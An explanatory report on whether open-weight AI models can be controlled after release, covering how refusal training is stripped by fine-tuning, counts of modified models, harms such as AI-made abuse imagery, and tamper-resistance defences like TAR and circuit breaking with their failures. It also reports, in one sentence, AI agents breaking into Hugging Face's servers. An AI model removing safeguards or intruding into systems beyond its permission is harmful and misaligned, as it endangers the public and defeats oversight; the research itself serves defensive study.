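# Can open-weight AI models be controlled after release? The research and its use in proportionate regulation

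## Open-weight models and the controls that end at release

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most of the best-known chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, instead run on computers that their developers own or rent, and users send requests over the internet without receiving a copy of the model. Developers control a hosted model for as long as the service runs, but they give up most of that control over an open-weight model when they release it. Regulators who want to limit the harm open-weight models can do therefore need to know which controls still work on a downloaded copy, and a young field of research is trying to find out.

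### Weights and how training sets them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the function, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the mathematical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*. Anyone who has the weights file needs only suitable hardware and fairly standard software to run the model.

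Training sets the weights in stages, and the first, pretraining, costs by far the most. The weights start out as random numbers. A training program feeds the model trillions of tokens of text and compares its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The weights come to encode facts about chemistry or tax law that nobody entered by hand, because text about those subjects is hard to predict without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

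Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the cost. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples of harmful requests followed by replies that decline them. It changes how the model tends to respond to such requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may still hold the relevant chemistry in its weights.

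Much of the difficulty with open weights follows from this order of training. A model's knowledge is already deeply embedded when the developer adds restraints late in the process, using relatively little training. Anyone who has the weights can then continue training from where the developer stopped.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Newspapers and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but in software the term means that the source code is public and the licence lets anyone use and modify it with few conditions. Bengio and colleagues arrange AI models on a scale of access. At the closed end are models that only the company can use, followed by models available through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). Next come models with downloadable weights, and at the open end are models whose weights, training data and code are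 all public without restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models are well short of the open end because Meta published the weights and the code for running them, but withheld the training code and attached restrictive licence terms.

Few prominent releases go further. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. A Swiss public consortium is an exception because it released weights, data and training code together. The terms are still used loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, for example, describes Moonshot's Kimi as both open-weight and open-source.

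Control after release depends on the weights. Public data and code help outsiders understand or rebuild a model, but a person can run and alter it without either. A licence may forbid harmful uses and may allow the developer to sue people who breach it, but it has no technical effect on the weights.

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first, with 337 points on an index of general capability. A hosted model had reached that score about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, leads the American open-weight models with 323. Other prominent Chinese models are DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen family. Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection all released open models this autumn, according to *Hugging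 Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The survey also counted more than 170,000 models that other people had built on Qwen. Alibaba does not have the control over these models that it has over its own releases.

### What the developer of a hosted model can do

A company that hosts its model handles every user's requests, so it can watch them for signs of abuse. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add that a host can check who its users are, limit how much they use the model and block them at any time. It can also replace a faulty model for everyone at once or switch it off.

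These controls work best in combination. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Monitoring made the other steps possible. If the same people had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no requests to monitor or accounts to ban.

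| Control | With a hosted model | After the weights are public | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can inspect requests and look for patterns of abuse | A private copy need not report anything to the developer | No |
| Input and output filters | Filters run on the host's servers, out of users' reach | The developer can supply filters, but users can switch them off | Only for users who keep them |
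| User checks and bans | The host can identify, limit and block users | Anyone with a copy can run it; companies that host copies can still ban their own customers | Only on hosted copies |
| Patches | The host replaces the model for everyone | The developer can publish a better version, but users may keep the old one | Only for users who update |
| Withdrawal | The host ends the service | Websites can delete their copies; copies elsewhere remain | No |
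| Refusal training | It sits in the weights, which users cannot reach | It travels with the weights, which users can change | Until someone changes it |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how control after release differs between hosted and open-weight models. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version encouraged self-harm and was excessively sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, in two sizes. When Casper and colleagues described the contrast, the larger model was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If gpt-oss had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies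 they had already downloaded. This does not mean that gpt-oss was more dangerous than GPT-4o, or less.

The table makes hosting look slightly better than it is. Solaiman and colleagues point out that thieves can steal API keys. Monitoring also subjects people who have done nothing wrong to surveillance. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can override the model's safeguards this way. An open-weight release should therefore be compared with a hosted service whose controls sometimes fail, though a host that discovers a failure can usually act on it.

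Not everyone can run every open-weight model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took at least eight specialised processors, at about $25,000 each, before the cost of servers. Smaller models ran on a personal computer. People without the specialised processors can rent them, or buy access from a company that hosts the model, and that company can monitor and ban its customers much as OpenAI can. The cost of hardware therefore preserves some control over the largest open-weight models. This control weakens as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve, and it does little to restrain a well-funded group.

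### What open weights are good for

Any rule that restricts open weights also restricts their benefits. Most of these benefits arise because people can use the model without going through an intermediary, which is also why the controls end at release.

Research depends heavily on open-weight models. Some work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, needs direct access to the parameters, which an ordinary API does not give. Citing the Hugging Face survey, 凤凰网 reports that at the most recent editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge, in the same paper that sets out the risks, that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

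A more everyday benefit is privacy, because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send sensitive records to another company's servers. The model also stays the same unless the organisation changes it, whereas a provider can change a hosted model without notice. But this privacy also means that the developer cannot see whether a clinic is using the model to process patients' notes or a criminal is using it to plan fraud.

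Almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, and this competition pushes prices down. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The saving can be large even against the best hosted models. On a software engineering test cited by 凤凰网, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Openness explains only part of the price difference, since Chinese developers have also designed their models to run efficiently on scarce chips.

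People can also adapt an open model to needs that no large company has much reason to serve. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, built by a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, and a model small enough to run on a phone that farmers in East Africa use to diagnose diseased cassava plants where there is no signal. These models are far from the frontier, so a rule that applied only to the most capable models would not affect them. Tse and colleagues keep the scope of their framework narrow to avoid hindering the wider open ecosystem.

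The most disputed benefit of open weights is independent scrutiny. Outsiders who hold the weights can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and look for flaws that the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues think this makes flaws more likely to be found, but doesn't guarantee it. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, went further, arguing in a public letter that open models strengthen defence and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

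One incident does support the letter's case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models for help, CBS News reports. This single case shows that a control which stops attackers can also stop defenders, and that an open model lets defenders get around it, but lets attackers do so too.

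### Four questions about control

Controllability, in the sense of how far anyone can still limit what a model does, who uses it and where it spreads once its weights are public, is too broad a thing to measure all at once. It helps to split it into four questions:

1. Can a developer keep dangerous knowledge out of the model?
2. Can safeguards survive when other people modify the model?
3. Can anyone see how people use the model, or trace a copy or an output back to its source?
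4. Can anyone withdraw the copies?

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, if a developer managed to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, users would find less in it to misuse, even though nobody could see who was using it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the useful measure of a safeguard is how much time, data and money it takes to remove. Withdrawing a model after release is closer to impossible. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional", since a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Deleting a model from a website may still have a measurable effect, because casual users may not look for it elsewhere, though determined ones will.

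Regulators need the answers because a duty works only if the people bound by it can still carry it out, and no developer can recall every copy of a public model. The answers also help regulators judge whether a rule requires more than its aim needs and whether its burden outweighs the harm it prevents, since a safeguard that a stranger can remove in an afternoon is worth much less than one that takes months to remove.

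## How easily and how often refusals are removed in practice

Refusal training can be removed in less than an afternoon. In May 2026, a newspaper removed the refusals from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes, and public websites now host thousands of models that people have altered in similar ways. It is much harder to establish how much harm those models do.

### Why refusal training is shallow

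Research on the internal workings of models suggests that refusal training leaves their knowledge largely intact. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that later training changed the internal pattern behind refusal but preserved the patterns that represent knowledge. It also cites evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A model can therefore lose its refusals while still representing the request as harmful.

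Safety training also mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training, one token at a time. It measured the difference at each position using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)), where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the versions with and without safety training give to token *t*, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the two versions give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Training had mostly taught the models to open with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings make a model look much safer because harmless text usually follows a refusal. Even a model with no safety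 training tended to continue safely once its answer began that way.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 work for this and does not include a new survey of models. Other researchers are trying to build deeper safeguards that are harder to remove.

### How quickly refusals come off

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* republished the results of a test that the Financial Times ran with Alice, a company that does safety testing for AI developers. The Financial Times used publicly available software and no specialist hardware to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered model then answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question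 about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The ten-minute figure applies only to the Meta model. The software's maker said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of that model's release.

Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta assesses what its open models can do and holds back any model it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both accounts describe checks before release, and neither company argued that its models' refusals would last.

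These tests show that the altered models will answer, but not that their answers are useful. Toxicology textbooks already print lethal doses, and the newspaper did not report whether the credit card code worked.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested a larger sample, giving 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unmodified ones, with their safeguards still in place, complied with 19.2%. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a model doesn't need to be large to rarely refuse. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgement of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. But partial answers counted as compliance,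 so the 80% includes some responses of limited use.

Removal was already cheap in 2024. Sokhansanj reports that one team stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights that year for under $200. Removal has since come to require less skill. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that it once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for an average person. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the safety-testing company Alice, says a laptop costing about $400 is enough. Alice has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the newspaper's own ten-minute test with Llama supports his point.

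### How many modified models there are

In 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by WXXI News. Other surveys have counted a wider or narrower range of models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) separated original modified models from repackaged copies, which are mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced family relationships between models and training datasets, and included models that never had safeguards.

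| Survey | What it counted on Hugging Face | Count |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | Models altered by one technique, 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | Models altered to remove safeguards, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggest weakened safeguards, to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without adequate safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them, published August 2025 | 11,598 |

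The totals are not comparable with one another, but the growth is hard to dispute. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models per month before a tool that automates refusal removal appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. Each original had 2.4 repackaged copies on average, so copies often remain available when a hosting site deletes the original.

Download figures look more alarming than they should. The maker of the software in the Financial Times test claims 13 million downloads for models that people created with it. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million across his 8,608 repositories, although one unmodified model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million alone. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a user who starts a new cloud machine may download the same model again. But one downloaded copy can also serve many people through an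 application. Lin and colleagues report more than 19 million downloads for one model on their list, but it is Mistral's original, unmodified 7-billion-weight base model.

None of these numbers measures how many copies people use to cause harm. Developers can't see what happens on private machines, and some uses are legitimate. Security researchers study attacks with models that don't refuse, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The nearest thing to evidence about use is the software people have built on the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It classified them with a language model, whose accuracy no human checked. The model labelled 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. The applications had about 11,600 stars (roughly,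 users' bookmarks) between them, or about seven each, so most of them probably have few users.

The number of these applications began to grow faster in mid-2025, as a service that lets people install models with a single command matured. The automated removal tool appeared months later. Easier removal increased the supply of modified models, but demand from application builders seems to have depended more on how easy the models were to install.

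Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on models without safeguards, for purposes including erotic role-play and writing malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. The applications breached the licence terms of at least a quarter of the open models they used, which shows that a licence alone can do little to restrict use.

### Losing refusals by accident

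People also weaken refusals without meaning to. When a company fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions, it changes many of the weights that refusal training adjusted, and its data contains no examples of refusals. Casper and colleagues list both harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attacks among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe on release.

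The loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data varies a good deal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models from Google and Meta became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, though training on harmful examples reduced their safety more. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a comparatively modest loss from ordinary harmless data. A fine-tuned model may therefore be nearly as safe as the original or a good deal less safe, and its developer will not know which without testing it.

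Counting refusals can miss some of the damage from fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models, including OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini, on general instruction data. GPT-4o-mini still refused most harmful requests afterwards, but some of the answers it did give were more toxic, and one version produced a death threat that the original did not. Hosted models can therefore also lose safety by accident, but a host can test its customers' fine-tuned versions and shut them down.

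Training a model to reason at length before it answers may also weaken its refusals. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two small open reasoning models answered 54% to 58% of unsafe requests, while ordinary open chat models answered 6% to 22%. A third reasoning model scored about as well as the chat models, although in many cases the test recorded no usable answer from it. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that reasoning training caused the higher rates.

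People who weaken a model's safety by accident may matter to regulators as much as those who do it on purpose, because there are so many of them. If one in twenty of the more than 170,000 models built on Qwen had lost its refusals by accident, that would be about 8,500 models, as many as Sokhansanj found in his whole survey. The true share is unknown. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models derived from four small open ones and examined a selection for lost safety. That selection can't be used to estimate the share, because it deliberately mixed harmless fine-tunes with models whose makers had removed refusals on purpose. A duty to re-test after fine-tuning could work for companies that weaken a model by mistake, but someone who set out to weaken one would ignore it.

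### Documented harms and feared ones

The best-documented harm from modified open models involves images and comes more from adding abilities than from removing refusals. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get such material off the internet, reaches the same view from its analysts' casework. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders because the models run offline without moderation. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum. Offenders had trained some of them to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims.

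The same analysts saw offenders warn one another against using hosted models because they feared the companies would keep records and identify them. Some forums banned members who tried using them. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring deters people and that open weights let them avoid being monitored. But monitoring is far from a complete deterrent, since WXXI News notes that people have also made abuse imagery with popular hosted chatbots.

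The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that several open-source video models, which were released that year and which offenders adopted immediately, may have contributed to the rise. The charity cautions that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. IWF (2026) found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 still images, compared with just over 4,500. These totals include material from both closed and open models, and they exclude material that offenders make and keep offline. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing such imagery, notes that AI safety researchers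 already recognise it as an immediate and quantifiable marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what existing technology made possible.

Evidence about text models is more limited. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums, where experienced users were coaching beginners. The listings show criminal interest. WXXI News also reports that one member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building.

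The evidence on biological weapons concerns what models could do, rather than actual attempts to use them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic could catch suspicious users of Claude because it hosts the model, so a lack of known cases is less reassuring for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

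## Training methods meant to make safeguards hard to remove

Because ordinary refusal training is so easy to remove, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Most of their methods work on a finished model, so a developer can add one without repeating the costly pretraining. Developers of these defences have reported resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights after processing a batch of examples. Other researchers who test the defences usually defeat them in far fewer steps. Casper and colleagues put the most resistance outside testers have confirmed at several hundred steps, and note that the longest-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

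### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning is further training meant to remove or suppress the dangerous knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. A developer gathers a "forget set" of text on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then trains the model to perform worse on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set.

The simplest way to do this is to reverse normal training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to raise the error −log *p* instead of lowering it. Other methods act on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next. Representation noising, or RepNoise, trains a model until its activations for harmful text resemble random noise.

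Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also acts on activations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training a model to keep its activations unchanged on ordinary text and to move them at right angles to the originals on harmful text. If *h* is the original list of numbers and *h*′ the new one, the aim for harmful text is *h* · *h*′ = 0, so that the new activations have no component in the old direction. The later layers learned to work with the old directions, and the hope is that they can do nothing useful with the new ones.

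Unlike other defences, circuit breaking can stop a model from answering a question even when the model is given the answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer. Models with circuit breaking still failed to answer, whereas a model that had never learned the subject could find the answer in the passage. This advantage disappeared when the researchers also fine-tuned the models with circuit breaking.

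### TAR: training against simulated attacks

These methods don't take account of what an attacker will do next. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, does. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then trained it against attacks that they simulated themselves. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

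λ₁ · E[*H*(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights that a simulated attack produces from θ, *H* measures how harmful the attacked model is, and E is the average over different attacks. *R* measures how much ordinary performance the model has lost before any attack. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. In the version of TAR for biology, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1.

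Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take the current weights and fine-tune a copy on harmful text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure the harm *H* in the attacked copy.
3. Work out which change to the original weights would lower that harm, and which would preserve ordinary performance.
4. Adjust the original weights by a weighted sum of the two changes, discard the copy and start again.

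Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds of training. Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the attacked copy 64 steps later would take a lot of computation, so they approximated the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. This let them apply the change that would improve the attacked copy directly to the original.

When the researchers chose *H* to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to produce an enormous error during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. They did better by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. *R* combines the usual prediction error on ordinary text with the squared distance ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² between the model's activations on that text and its activations before this stage began.

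Tests of TAR used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is harmless but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Guessing scores 25%. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% on the biology questions without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, the TAR model's average score was only 35.2%. The score of a model protected by an older unlearning method rose from 31.2% to 64.9%.

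This was a large improvement, but accuracy on other subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the versions of TAR for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. TAR also did less to protect refusals than to suppress knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR training had also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those it had trained on, but expected that further work could patch these gaps one by one.

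### Self-destructing models

A self-destructing model has weights that its developer has set so that harmful training also ruins the model's general ability. An attacker would get a model that complies with every request but can do very little. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed the name in 2023 for small language models of an older type, which they trained to be hard to adapt to a harmful task. Later defences apply the idea to chatbots.

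If one attempt ruins the model, an attacker can go back to an undamaged copy of the original file and try something else, so the defence has to make every promising attack wreck the model. The defence also does nothing if nobody trains the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper whose tests included a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity instead, with far fewer resources and without changing the weights.

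### Why outside tests give worse results

Researchers have carefully retested both RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the developers' test five times with the same code, model and three settings, so the runs differed only by chance. At two of those settings, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

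TAR did no better. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, while the version described above claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues repeated three 1,000-step attacks that TAR's developers had reported as complete or partial failures. For each attack, the best of five runs raised the model's score on the biology questions above 60%, close to its score before unlearning. Some runs failed, so TAR could force an attacker to try more than once.

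Small changes in settings made the attacks more reliable. Much of TAR's effect seemed to come from the first few steps of fine-tuning, when the model's error rose sharply and the weights changed too abruptly for the model to recover. Attacks that avoided this early disruption usually succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues had encountered a similar problem while developing TAR, and changing *H* evidently did not fully solve it.

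Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures. Of the 28 attacks in the earlier TAR paper, 20 were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with the same data. Two attacks largely broke the defence, as the developers reported, but those two made up only 2/28 of the average. A real attacker who found one that worked would have no reason to use the other 26.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on text chosen to exclude the restricted subject, after which it could again answer most of the biology questions. RepNoise largely failed after training on 100 harmless examples. A model cannot relearn virology from text that doesn't discuss it, so the defences must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same thing with circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. This fine-tuning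 did not change models that had never seen the dangerous material, which is one reason to think that filtering the data before pretraining is the stronger approach.

Suppressed knowledge can resurface without fine-tuning when a tester changes the format of the questions. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, which looked like complete ignorance, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat. A later release no longer had this weakness, but it responded to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous.

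Another part of the explanation is that each defence of this type trains against a narrow class of attacks, as Casper and colleagues point out. They suggest that a wider variety might produce more general resistance. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that recent defences against harmful fine-tuning were vulnerable to well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. These attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from less than 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence and the test.

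*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the same Llama 3 model, testing each against the same eleven attacks. The table gives results for four of the methods. Fluency is the model's score for long written answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Biology score before attack | Biology score after the most effective tampering | Fluency before attack |
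|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Reversed training on the forget set | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

Before any attack, circuit breaking lowers the biology score almost to the level of guessing and barely affects fluency. But Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading methods. TAR was the exception in their tests, but the TAR model could hardly write coherent text, which makes it impractical to release.

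Counts of how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard can resist are less exact than they look. Across ten earlier studies listed by O'Brien and colleagues, the longest attack ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and the largest batch ranged from 1 to 128 examples per step. Some attacks also continued long after they had succeeded. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the limit of current techniques lower than the paper does, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred. *TamperTest*, another testing framework from 2026, tries to address the problem by measuring a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

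### TamperBench

By 2026 there were dozens of defences, but their developers had tested them in ways too different to compare. TamperBench is an attempt to test them all in the same way. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) presented it in *TAMPERBENCH* at the data-mining conference KDD in August. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added a defence.

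The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data to represent accidental tampering, six train it on harmful examples in various ways, and one alters its internal activity while it runs. For each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

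The 10% cap excludes attacks that produce a model that agrees to harmful requests but is too damaged to help with them. Without the cap, the most "harmful" version of one Qwen model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. The cap also makes the test fair to self-destructing models, since an attack that triggers the destruction doesn't count.

TamperBench measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that comes with an automatic grader. For each answer, a language model records whether the tested model refused (*r* = 1 if it did, 0 if it didn't) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is. The score is

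(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

so a refusal scores 0, and a detailed and wholly convincing answer scores 1. After malicious tampering, the undefended Llama 3 model refused about 10% of requests, and its answers averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Its average score was 0.85. The grader does not check whether instructions would work, so a confident answer full of mistakes can also score highly.

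For all 21 models, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of the smallest models refused about as rarely as the larger ones but scored a little lower because their answers were worse.

The five added defences achieved little. After malicious tampering, models with circuit breaking and two models trained to withstand disturbances to their internal activity refused requests about as often as the undefended model. TAR did lower the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, and the TAR model still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering. But even before tampering, that model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from failing to give answers in the required format, but more lenient marking raised the score only to 24%.

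CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, preserved the model's general ability. It lowered the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87. It helped more against accidental loss of safeguards, reducing the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Two of CRL's developers also worked on TamperBench.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. On two of the models, four of the seven defences, including a self-destructing method, scored within 0.04 of the undefended version. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the models remained harmful after tampering. TAR helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two. These results may somewhat understate how well the defences work, because the researchers used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit a different model. When they tuned the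 settings of two defences, both usually did less damage to general ability, but neither withstood a full-strength attack.

Most of the tested models are much smaller than Kimi K3. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as 8-billion-weight models from the same families, and under one attack the largest scored 0.93. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model of Kimi K3's size. TamperBench also measured only whether models refuse, so it does not show how well a model resists tampering if it never had the harmful knowledge.

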